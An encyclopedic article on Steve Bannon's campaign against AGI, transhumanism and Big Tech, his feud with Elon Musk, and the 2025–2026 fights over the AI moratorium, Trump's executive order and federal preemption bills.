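# Steve Bannon's opposition to AGI, Big Tech and federal preemption of state AI laws

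## Bannon's career, the War Room and his quarrel with the tech right

Steve Bannon (born 1953) is an American political strategist and broadcaster. He was chief executive of Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign and White House chief strategist in 2017, and since 2019 he has hosted *War Room*, a daily political show. During Trump's second term he has become one of the American right's loudest opponents of unregulated artificial intelligence. He wants the government to impose legal controls on the companies that build the most capable systems and to break up the largest technology firms, and he wants those firms' owners out of Trump's movement.

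That last demand sets Bannon against other Trump supporters. He speaks for the MAGA populists, the nationalist, working-class wing of the movement. His opponents within it are the tech right, a group of investors, founders and officials from the technology industry who joined Trump's coalition. They include Elon Musk, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who became Trump's adviser on AI. Much of the tech right leans towards accelerationism, the view that companies should develop AI as fast as possible under few legal limits.

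Most of the quarrel concerns systems that go beyond today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as Jon Stokes notes in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used the term much more loosely, calling all AI "Super Intelligence". Bannon also talks about the "singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI can improve itself and no one can control technical change any longer.

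### From Goldman Sachs to the White House

Bannon was a naval officer from 1977 to 1983, then earned an MBA at Harvard and worked as an investment banker at Goldman Sachs. He helped found the nationalist website Breitbart News in 2007 and ran it from 2012, with funding from the billionaire Mercer family. Trump hired him in 2016 and fired him after seven months in the White House. A jury convicted Bannon of contempt of Congress in 2022, and he served four months in 2024. In April 2026 the Supreme Court threw out the ruling that had upheld this conviction, according to a headline on Fortune's *Steve Bannon* page. He also pleaded guilty in New York in February 2025 to fraud over donations for a border wall.

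Bannon dates his populism to the financial crisis of 2008. In The Harvard Salient's *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, from early 2025, he recalls how Goldman Sachs, close to bankruptcy, became a bank holding company over a weekend and could borrow cheaply from the Federal Reserve. His father, meanwhile, sold AT&T shares he had held for decades because a television pundit had told viewers to raise cash. Bannon now says that the government is repeating the pattern with technology, letting a few firms grow until it cannot do without them while the public underwrites their losses. So his hostility to Silicon Valley grew out of an older hostility to Wall Street, and he held both before he said much about AGI.

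### War Room as a political instrument

After a visit, Inskeep (2025) reported in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* that Bannon broadcasts from a basement studio near the Capitol for 22 hours a week, four on each weekday and two on Saturday. The size of his audience is less clear. Bannon told the student editors at Harvard that his was "the number two podcast in the nation every day", with listeners in the millions, but the ranking site Podcharts regularly puts it only among the top ten political podcasts. YouTube and Spotify acted against the show in November 2020 after violent remarks about Anthony Fauci and the director of the FBI, and YouTube closed its account in January 2021. A 2023 Brookings Institution study ranked the show as a leading source of false and unsubstantiated statements among political podcasts.

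Bannon's influence on legislation probably depends more on what his listeners do than on how many there are. "We're there to give actionable information to activists," he told Becker in October 2025 (*Steve Bannon*), contrasting the War Room with Fox News. The actions include taking up local party posts (the "precinct strategy"), monitoring elections and phoning members of Congress. The callers are the sort of people who vote in Republican primaries, so a modest number of them carry more weight with Republican legislators than a poll would. Bannon used this method in June 2025 against the AI moratorium, a proposal to stop US states from enforcing their own AI laws.

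He also claims to have access to the president. Asked whether he talks to Trump much, he told Inskeep, "Enough. And he watches the show." The visa dispute described below shows that Trump does not always follow his advice.

AI takes up a growing share of the show's airtime. Fortune (2026) described the show in June as running "episode after episode" against AI companies over copyright, jobs and other grievances. Guests have included Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns against the unchecked development of superintelligence. Joe Allen, the show's transhumanism editor, discusses AI regularly. Transhumanism is the aim of using technology to change or surpass the human body and mind. According to Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, Allen has a master's degree from Boston University, where he studied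 cognitive science and human evolution in relation to religion, and spent years touring as an arena rigger for concerts and cage fights.

Allen (2023) set out his case in *Dark Aeon*, which runs to some 500 pages. War Room Books published it and Bannon wrote the foreword, so the book carries his endorsement, but the argument is Allen's. The two men even define transhumanism differently. Allen calls it "the great merger of humankind with the Machine" and believes it has already begun, with billions of people on their smartphones. Bannon nearly always uses the word for something still to come, the deliberately enhanced human being.

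### The argument against transhumanism

Readers have to piece together Bannon's argument from interviews because he has never set it out in a treatise. He made much the same argument in each of his 2025 interviews.

Bannon says that AGI, robotics, quantum computing, advanced chip design and gene editing are all accelerating and converging on a point where, he told Becker, "you're now Homo sapiens 1.5 or 2.0". To show how near this is, he usually cites Musk, whose company Neuralink puts chips in people's brains. Neuralink's first implants went to paralysed patients, which most people would consider medicine. Bannon's forecast that parents will face a choice about enhancement within five or ten years is a guess.

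Bannon also claims that the technologists who drive all this want to escape death, saying "all of them focus on one thing: eternal life". His evidence is what they tell him in person, which nobody else can check. Public statements give him some support. In October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took the post to mean that AI should replace humanity. But that is one man's post, and Stokes, a Christian who builds AI writing tools for a living, writes in Blaze Media that many people in the field have no love for transhumanism.

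The most important step in Bannon's argument does not depend on theology. It concerns what would happen if enhancement were legal and on sale. Bannon told The Harvard Salient that at least a third of the population would say "chip me up", for a better golf game or a child's place at Harvard. Once a tenth have done it, he thinks, a third will follow quickly, because Catholic, Muslim or Jewish parents who refuse on principle will watch their children fall behind. Nobody forces anyone, but refusing becomes too hard to keep up. This works like an arms race, and a secular reader can accept it without believing anything about souls. Private conscience cannot hold out against that kind of competition, which explains why Bannon, who says that culture is upstream from politics, concludes that here "you're going to need some regulatory apparatus".

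Bannon's religious beliefs are why he thinks losing the race would be a catastrophe and not merely unfair. He believes that the Holy Spirit gave human beings God's image and likeness. "And now this is man doing it," he told Stokes in late December 2025. He sees remaking human beings as usurping God, and described it to Becker as "an exact mockery of God". He adds that "you can't unwind this." Allen told Salon in mid-2025 that Bannon means the charge of blasphemy against the Holy Spirit "in a much more literal sense than I would take it myself". But Allen did not think Bannon meant it literally when he called Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic horsemen of the apocalypse.

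Bannon describes AGI as one of the five converging technologies and says it speeds up the others. He also argues that control over it has already slipped, since three or four companies have "the ability to go to artificial general intelligence with no controls at all". He points to technologists who predict that AI will make all the decisions within ten years, and asks who agreed to that.

Stokes treats Bannon's "summoning the demon" as the same warning that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book arguing that a superintelligence would kill everyone while pursuing some goal of its own. The two warnings only partly overlap. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a machine that its makers cannot control, while Bannon objects to what happens if the makers succeed. On his premises, even an obedient AGI that gave people long lives and better brains would end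 humanity as God made it. Better engineering could in principle address Yudkowsky and Soares's fear, but not Bannon's objection. The phrase comes from Musk, who said in 2014 that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", and Bannon has since used it against him.

Not all religious conservatives follow Bannon. Rachel Bovard, a conservative policy advocate who calls transhumanism a threat "from the pathetic boardrooms of hell", wants AI used in medicine and transport and warns her side against "a Luddite crouch". Bannon calls himself a Luddite and admires what the Luddites attempted, but he studies the algorithms to run his own show. Stokes, who believes in supernatural evil, compares the talk of demon-summoning to boys telling ghost stories round a campfire, chiefly because he does not expect superintelligence to arrive. That objection does not address the arms race over enhancement.

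### The feud with Musk

Musk was the first technologist Bannon attacked by name, though the two had been allies for a while. Mediaite's *Steve Bannon Goes Nuclear on ‘Truly Evil’ and ‘Racist’ Elon Musk* reported that Musk spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars on Trump's return to office. Bannon credited him with coming over to Trump's side in mid-2024, with the idea for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was meant to cut federal spending, and with the money and social media platform he could bring to populist parties in Europe.

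The break came in December 2024 over immigration. The H-1B visa lets US employers hire skilled foreign workers, and technology companies rely on it. Bannon wanted to abolish it, arguing that it undercuts American workers. Musk lobbied Trump to keep it and posted that he would "go to war" on the issue. He also promoted a post that used a slur for the program's American critics. Bannon later said that Musk had used the slur himself, and Inskeep corrected him. Trump sided with Musk. Bannon replied that he would like to staple an exit visa to every foreign graduate's diploma.

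In January 2025 Bannon's attacks on Musk became personal. The Irish Times' *Steve Bannon condemns Elon Musk as ‘racist’ and ‘truly evil’* (2025) reported that he told the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera he had tolerated Musk for his money but would no longer do so, and would have him "run out of here by inauguration day". But Musk attended the inauguration on January 20 and went on to run DOGE from inside the government. In February Scaramuzzi (2025) interviewed Bannon for La Repubblica and asked him about having called Musk a parasitic illegal immigrant. By April Bannon's complaint was more sober, and Michigan Public's *Steve Bannon praises Trump's strategy, wants DOGE's receipts* reported that he wanted an audit of the savings Musk claimed.

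In June 2025, Trump and Musk fell out in public over the president's budget bill. Bannon urged Trump to investigate Musk, cut off his federal money and deport him, according to National Memo's *Bannon Urges Trump To Investigate, Defund And Deport Musk* (2025). He also called for the government to nationalize SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Trump did not deport Musk or seize the company. Bannon had spent months trying to divide the two men, but their own quarrel caused the split, and he then tried to widen it.

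Trump and Musk grew close again for a time. On October 8, 2026, Trump awarded Musk the National Medal of Science at a ceremony that also honoured Sergey Brin of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, as pictured in Esposito (2026), *Musk Ripped by Republican After MAGA U-Turn*. Musk put $400 million into Republican congressional campaigns that autumn, but the party lost both chambers. He then told the DealBook Summit, "I'm not MAGA," as McGreevy (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says he is 'not MAGA,' in departure from past comments*. Trump answered that people who veer from MAGA "don't do very well".

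Musk left 22 months later than Bannon had promised in January 2025. He left after an expensive defeat, and nothing in the record suggests that Bannon caused his departure. Republican infighting has continued since. Raw Story's *'Strap in': Trump's longtime ally predicts all-out GOP war after midterm wipeout* (2026) quotes Bannon on a Republican "civil war" in which his latest target is Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The October medals suggest that the rest of the technology industry remained welcome at the White House.

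### What "techno-feudalism" describes

Bannon says Musk and the others want techno-feudalism, an order in which a few technology owners rule and everyone else depends on them. The term is better known from the left-wing Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis, who argues that the owners of digital platforms live off rents as landlords do. In the Corriere interview, excerpted in Livingston's *Bannon Talks Techno-Feudalism*, Bannon said Musk's "half-baked ideas" were really about "the implementation of techno-feudalism on a global scale". Common Dreams quotes him comparing it to Italy in the 14th and 15th centuries. That is an odd and revealing example of feudalism, because the famous rulers of that time and place include bankers such as the Medici, who bought their way to control of a republic.

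Bannon's charge against Musk in the Corriere interview follows that pattern. He said Musk wants to be a trillionaire and uses his wealth to gain power and his power to protect his companies. Much of this is accurate. Musk's fortune did pass a trillion dollars for a time (Torres calls him a "former trillionaire"). He paid for a large share of a presidential campaign and then held a post with influence over federal spending while SpaceX was selling launches to NASA and the Pentagon. That was a conflict of interest even if Musk was entirely honest. Bannon's demand that Trump "defund" Musk made sense only because so much public money was flowing to his firms.

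Bannon is half right when he says that Google, Facebook, Amazon and Twitter have no competitors. A federal court found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but another rejected the government's monopoly case against Facebook's owner, Meta, in November 2025, and Twitter, now X, has several rivals. His figures are also inconsistent. In the Harvard interview he says the technology companies want a bailout of $500 billion, then a few minutes later says $500 million. The larger figure matches Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025, but they presented it as private investment.

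The weakest part of Bannon's argument is the claim that these men rule, which he has himself contradicted. Three days before the inauguration, he told Inskeep that Musk "has very little power" and that the billionaires would be on the platform because Trump had broken them. Two weeks later, in the New York Times interview covered by Raw Story's *'Disgusting and revolting': Bannon scorches billionaire MAGA devotees in NYT interview*, he said the same people were taking the country "back a millennium to feudalism". These claims are compatible only if he means that the billionaires would rule if nobody stopped them, which is a forecast. Musk spent $400 million in 2026 and got nothing for it, which counts against that forecast, at least where voters still decide.

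The rest is abuse. Bannon calls the oligarchs "atheistic 11-year-old boys" and Silicon Valley an "apartheid state". In a *War Room* broadcast recorded by Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as "boy geniuses"*, he calls AI founders people "who have really never accomplished anything in their lives". None of this could be evidence for or against an economic order, and the last claim is plainly false of people who built some of the largest companies in the world. The abuse also lumps together men who disagree. Stokes points out that Andreessen and Peter Thiel, another technology investor, regard themselves as opponents of Big Tech and of centralised power.

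Apart from the insults, the term expresses a position on antitrust law that Bannon shares with parts of the left. He calls himself a neo-Brandeisian, after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, meaning that he thinks the law should break up concentrated private power even where prices stay low. He praises Lina Khan, who pursued the technology companies as head of the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden. Becker objected that the retirement savings of the voters Bannon speaks for depend on a handful of these stocks. Bannon answered that the successor companies would be worth more in total than the monopolies they replaced, and that part of the present value is "AI fantasy", a bubble as bad as Pets.com. He gave no estimate for the first claim. The second is in some tension with his belief that AI is the most important thing in human history, though the dot-com crash did wipe out investors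 in a technology that went on to change the world.

Stokes raises a deeper problem, one that affects the AI controls Bannon wants as well as the breakups. The leading AI companies tell lawmakers that their own technology is dangerous in the wrong hands. Rules based on that claim could leave the market to the few firms able to comply, in which case Bannon would have helped create the concentration he opposes.

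## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Under federal preemption, federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Congress normally replaces the state rules with a national one, as it did for food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994. The AI moratorium of 2025 would have displaced state laws without replacing them, which Congress had almost never done before, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The name is misleading, because the moratorium would have paused state laws, not companies' work on AI. Bannon's reputation as a force in AI policy rests largely on the moratorium's defeat.

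### How the moratorium reached the Senate

In May 2024, Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, whose funders include Google and Amazon, proposed a "learning period moratorium." When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plans in early 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all asked it to override state laws, though several of them wanted some national framework in their place. Even Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who became the moratorium's main advocate in the House, had said in February 2025, "We can't preempt something with nothing."

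House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The ban was on pages 278 and 279, according to Insurance Journal's *Tax Bill's Bid to Ban New AI Rules Faces Bipartisan Blowback* (2025). The House passed the bill in May by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for it and admitted two weeks later that she had not known it contained the ban.

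The preemption measure was part of a budget "reconciliation" bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. Everything in a reconciliation bill must affect the budget, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, tied the measure to broadband funding. States that suspended their AI laws could share $500 million in new grants, but any state that took the new money would also put at risk its share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband fund.

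That leverage would have worked best on states with small budgets. Montana and New York were to receive similar sums from the large fund, but Obsolete put Montana's share at 22 percent of its state budget and New York's at 0.3 percent. California and New York, whose laws the moratorium's supporters complained about most, could have afforded to refuse the money. Bannon made the same point, using obscenities, when he accused Cruz of forcing Republican states to choose between rural internet and protection from AI.

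Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been the most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. The exemption applied only if the laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and companies could have argued in court for years over what that meant.

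### Fifty rulebooks or none

Supporters of preemption argue that a company should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. Legislators introduced AI bills in every state in 2025 and enacted some in 40 of them, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported by LexisNexis (2025). Marc Andreessen calls the patchwork of state laws "a startup killer" because a new company, unlike Google, cannot pay lawyers to keep track of them. Supporters add that the delay caused by complying with these laws would help China. Trump made both arguments when he said that either the United States or China would win and that nobody could build AI if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states".

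Supporters of preemption exaggerate the burden of complying with different state laws, though the burden is real. Obsolete asked them for state AI laws that required contradictory things. Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute replied that state legislation contained 57 different definitions of AI. Differing definitions are untidy and expensive to deal with, but they are not a contradiction, and he gave no example of one. In practice, a company can usually follow the strictest rule that applies to it. The argument that state laws burden start-ups is also weak against laws such as New York's RAISE Act, which legislators aimed at some of the largest AI developers. China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and Chinese companies have still narrowed the gap with American ones.

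Bannon and his allies called the moratorium "AI amnesty", borrowing a word from the immigration debate that Trump's supporters had hated for years. The label cast the companies as lawbreakers about to escape punishment. Other Republicans objected on grounds of states' rights. Greene said she would not vote for "destroying federalism for 10 years". States' rights can't be Bannon's main reason, since he wants a federal regulator himself. His better argument was that Congress had no law ready to replace the state laws. He complained that someone who wants "a license to do nails" on Capitol Hill faces more regulation than the leading AI companies.

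The history of privacy law supports Bannon's objection. California passed a privacy law in 2018 despite industry warnings about a patchwork of state laws, and six years later Congress still had not passed a national one. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the same objection in the New York Times in June 2025, warning of "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

### The last 24 hours

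*The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* (Nguyen, 2025), published in The Verge, gives the fullest account of what happened next. At about 8 a.m. on Monday, June 30, Bannon took a call from Mike Davis, a lawyer close to the Trump administration who runs the conservative Article III Project. Bannon disliked the moratorium but thought Blackburn's compromise had settled it, and he had other parts of the bill to cover. Davis told him the compromise was worse than the original and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. So the campaign on Bannon's show was Davis's idea.

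The two men and their guests attacked the moratorium on air for hours and urged listeners to contact their senators. Davis said afterwards that "3,000 people made 9,000 contacts". After Davis's hour, Bannon spoke to Blackburn by phone and promised her his audience's support if she dropped the deal.

By 2 p.m. lobbyists were hearing that Senator Marsha Blackburn might vote against the moratorium. At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on air that she would, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters the opposite. Blackburn confirmed Bannon's report at 8 p.m., and an hour later she filed an amendment to delete the moratorium, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as cosponsor.

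Cruz still hoped that Trump would save the moratorium. Trump had reportedly approved the compromise over the weekend, and a public statement from him would probably have won over many Republicans. Davis says he told "the key people in the Trump administration" not to support it. Lobbyists expected a statement at 1 a.m., but none came. At about 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis cast the one vote against because he was opposing all amendments on principle, according to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (Mowshowitz, 2025). Bannon called the result "our Lexington and Concord against AI".

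### What the 99 votes were worth

The margin makes the campaign look more persuasive than it was. The Democrats and the independents allied with them had 47 seats. Blackburn and two Republicans who had long distrusted technology companies, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, brought the total to 50. An amendment fails on a tie unless the vice president votes for it, so the opponents needed one more senator. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, signed on late that evening as the 51st.

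After that, the other 49 Republicans could no longer save the moratorium. Voting for it would only have put them on record supporting an unpopular measure, with no word from Trump to justify it, and 48 of them voted to delete it. These votes are better evidence that senators dislike publicly backing a losing measure than of MAGA's influence. Nguyen treats them as "a blatant demonstration of MAGA political capital", but they included Cruz's, and *War Room* almost certainly had not persuaded him.

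Collins supplied the decisive 51st vote, but Nguyen's account does not connect her vote with Bannon or Davis. Two other Republicans, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, had also expressed doubts, so someone else might have supplied it. Opponents had worried that John Thune, the Republican leader, would restore the moratorium through a last-minute package of amendments, but he could hardly do that after 99 senators had voted to remove it.

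### How much Bannon caused

Bannon's claim therefore depends mostly on Blackburn. He had access to her, because he correctly announced her decision two hours before she did. The Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists who were tracking the votes gave him and Davis all the credit. So did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, who said that "it basically went down the way" the two men described. Van Beek was not a neutral witness, because the institute later worked with Bannon on other campaigns, but he had also lobbied against the moratorium and could have claimed some of the credit himself.

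The evidence that the phone campaign mattered is weaker. The figures are Davis's own, and 9,000 contacts would average only 90 per senator, which seems unlikely to have frightened a senator who had already heard from their own governor. Blackburn's spokeswoman, Audrey Cook, denied that Bannon had persuaded the senator to drop the deal. Her denial doesn't settle the question either, because any senator would want to deny taking instructions from a podcaster.

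Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* (2025) instead gives much of the credit to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, and to campaign groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. On the Sunday night, LawAI published an analysis arguing that the compromise might not protect the laws Blackburn wanted to keep. Advocacy groups took it to Senate leaders on Monday, the same day Bannon and Davis were calling. Blackburn herself said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Her statement combines a worry about children and creators that matches LawAI's analysis with one about conservatives that sounds more like *War Room*.

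Others had been fighting the moratorium for weeks when Bannon joined them. Fortune (2025) reported that a bipartisan group of state attorneys general wrote to Congress against it on May 16, before the House voted. More than 200 state legislators followed in early June. By the time the Senate began voting, 37 attorneys general and 17 governors had asked its Republican leaders to drop the moratorium, and Anthropic had lobbied against it. Blackburn had also opposed it until that weekend, so Bannon only had to help her back out of a deal she had made the day before.

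Bannon and Davis probably helped by assuring her that the party's base would thank her for it, but they did not create the majority against the moratorium. Davis may have done more by keeping Trump quiet, though the only evidence for that is Davis's own account.

Fear of AGI seems to have had little to do with the moratorium's defeat. Mowshowitz, who worries about AI catastrophes himself, wrote that such worries had essentially nothing to do with the opposition that killed it. Transformer bet that a moratorium covering only state laws against extreme risks would have passed.

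### The defence bill

The supporters of preemption then looked for another bill that Congress had to pass. On November 17, 2025, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republican leaders might add preemption to the annual defence policy bill, and Trump endorsed the plan the next day. On *War Room*, Bannon accused them of trying to slip it into a 9,000-page bill "in the dark of night", according to NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* (2025). A YouGov poll that week, conducted with the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies, found that adults opposed congressional preemption by three to one. This is only one poll, and most people had probably never considered the question, but it suggests that Bannon was not taking an unpopular position.

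Republican leaders left preemption out of the final defence bill in early December. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported that Scalise said the bill was not the "best place" for it. This was the White House's second defeat in Congress that year and another win for Bannon's side, but it is harder to tell how much Bannon himself contributed. The plan might well have failed without *War Room*, because it faced so much other opposition. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and the Democrat Brian Schatz had already promised that his party would block it. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, was calling the idea "an insult to voters".

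### Trump's executive order

The White House had meanwhile prepared to act without Congress. A draft executive order leaked on November 19, and The Verge reported that Bannon spent part of his Friday show on it. Trump was supposed to sign the order that day but did not. Republican leaders had asked the White House that day to hold off while Scalise tried to put preemption in the defence bill, so the delay may not have been Bannon's doing. After that attempt failed, the White House revived the order.

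Populists pitched two milder drafts of the executive order to the White House, according to Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* (2025). One made "human flourishing" the main goal of AI policy and gave state governors a part in shaping it. The other opposed only "woke state AI laws". Joe Allen, Bannon's AI expert, praised both on *War Room* and warned that Republicans would "get wrecked" if they handed the future to men like Musk and Altman. Republicans did lose both chambers of Congress eleven months later, but *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign.

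Trump signed his own version on December 11. A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, so the order, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), relies on pressure:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary must list the "onerous" ones and, as far as federal law allows, deny the states concerned some of their remaining broadband money.
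- Two federal regulators must look for grounds on which existing or new federal rules would override state law.
- Trump's advisers must draft a preemption bill for Congress.

The opponents got some of what they wanted. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the advisers' bill must not override state laws on child safety, data centres or the states' own use of AI, and the leaked draft had no such limits. Trump also called for a national framework that protects children, prevents censorship and respects copyright, which addresses almost exactly the complaints Davis had made in July. But the exemptions apply only to the proposal to Congress and do not stop the task force from suing a state over a child-safety law.

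Bannon blamed Trump's adviser David Sacks, rather than Trump, for the executive order targeting state AI laws. He told Axios that Sacks "completely misleads the President on preemption" (*Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, 2025). AlterNet's *MAGA slams Trump for 'humiliating' and 'entirely unenforceable' assault on states' rights* quoted a statement in which Bannon also wrongly called the order "entirely unenforceable".

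In April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act, an anti-discrimination law that Trump had singled out in the order. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later a court blocked the law, and state legislators moved to replace it with a narrower one. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, counts this as the task force's first win. Because Colorado gave way so quickly, the case is a poor test of whether the government's legal theories would hold up if a state contested them. The privacy group EPIC still maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

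Bannon's side defeated preemption twice in Congress, then lost when Trump issued his executive order. Bannon's method depends on legislators who fear their primary voters, but Trump was not going to face another primary and had wanted the order all along.

### Preemption bills in 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress the outline it had promised, asking it to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", shield developers from some lawsuits and not create a new federal rulemaking agency. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) warned that a lack of consensus could doom the effort. Blackburn had circulated her own draft, the Trump America AI Act, two days earlier. The law firm Alston & Bird found that it broadly shared the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability. The draft was consistent with Blackburn's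 position when she dropped the deal with Cruz in June 2025. She had never opposed preemption as such, but had said that states should keep their laws until Congress passed federal protections.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft federal law that would override state AI laws for three years. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) said the draft had put state lawmakers "on edge". In July they introduced a bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act, which would require licensed outside evaluators to check AI companies' models and practices for catastrophic risks.

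Anthropic took both sides in the preemption debate. In June it urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. In October Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, the government would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model, and state legislatures and courts could not suspend a model over catastrophic risks. Anthropic conceded that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In early December Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his staff had gone further than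 intended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

"AI amnesty" describes these bills less accurately than it described the moratorium, because they would replace state duties with federal ones. Both bills would override state laws on the most capable models, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but leave child-safety laws alone. That is close to the narrower moratorium that Transformer's writer thought would have passed. The bargain is awkward for Bannon because the state laws it would override are the ones closest to his fears about AGI. The bills also divide the 2025 coalition, since the allies who joined him to protect children would have less reason to defend those laws.

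By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the change, though they think a federal standard has become more likely.

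## Bannon's demands on Trump's AI policy: jobs, testing and China

Bannon attacks Trump's AI policy but stays loyal to Trump by blaming the people around the president. He mainly blames David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency until late March 2026. Bannon had already accused Sacks of misleading the president over state AI laws. In January, *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026) quoted Bannon as saying that the White House technology office was "basically captive to the tech 'Broligarchs'", his word for the industry's billionaires.

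Bannon's complaint about personnel has some merit. Sriram Krishnan, who worked on AI policy under Sacks, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm. The firm also backed Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund that campaigns against strict AI safeguards.

### The charge of crony capitalism

"This is not capitalism," Bannon said on *War Room* in late 2025, according to Raw Story's *'Dangerous': Steve Bannon leads MAGA civil war on Trump's AI policy*. "This is corporatism and crony capitalism." Under crony capitalism, companies prosper more through favours from officials than by competing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in December 2025 that Trump had awarded technology companies huge contracts, partly shielded them from his tariffs and helped broker deals for them in the Middle East, all of which fit the charge. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which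 makes the leading AI chips, said Trump answers his texts at any hour. Axios also lists lighter regulation, but that is weaker evidence because it can help a start-up as much as Google.

The White House's handling of Mythos in the spring of 2026 supports Bannon better. Mythos is an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to find and exploit security flaws, and the White House asked the company not to give more customers access to it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted that officials had no specific legal authority for this and no set threshold for stepping in. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI had a model almost as capable, but the government did not examine its plans for wider access as closely. When officials decide case by case, a company's standing with them can matter more than any rule. The system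 left room for OpenAI to buy gentler treatment, though this episode doesn't show that it did.

In September 2026 Bannon also accused AI chief executives of wanting to "socialize all the risk with the American people", including through bailouts, while keeping the profits. On *War Room* in November 2025, he had complained that "this is what we made the bet on for the economy" and said he "wouldn't trust these people to do anything", according to Media Matters.

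Bannon presents these demands as advice to a friend. He told Axios that catering to Big Tech was a trap for Trump because the "tech bros" would be "the first to jump ship" once the midterm campaign turned ugly. Musk distanced himself only after the party had lost. AI was rarely the main issue in those races, so the defeat is little evidence of whether Bannon was right. He also told Axios in May 2025 that jobs lost to AI would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential election, a prediction that can't yet be judged.

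### Four factions around the president

Mitchell, who covers the White House for the conservative Daily Signal, described four groups competing for Trump's attention in January 2026. Andreessen is the leading figure among the accelerationists. Bannon's populists want to protect jobs and rebuild manufacturing. A pro-family group worries about fake pornography and chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves. The national security group wants to keep American AI technology away from China.

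Bannon told Mitchell that the accelerationists were "on paper" by far the strongest of the four groups. Perrotta (2026) reported in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* that when Mitchell explained her findings on *War Room*, Bannon called the dispute "by far the most vicious and probably most important fight I've seen in Washington". An administration official told Mitchell that the controversy came only from who was pushing for AI and how they went about it.

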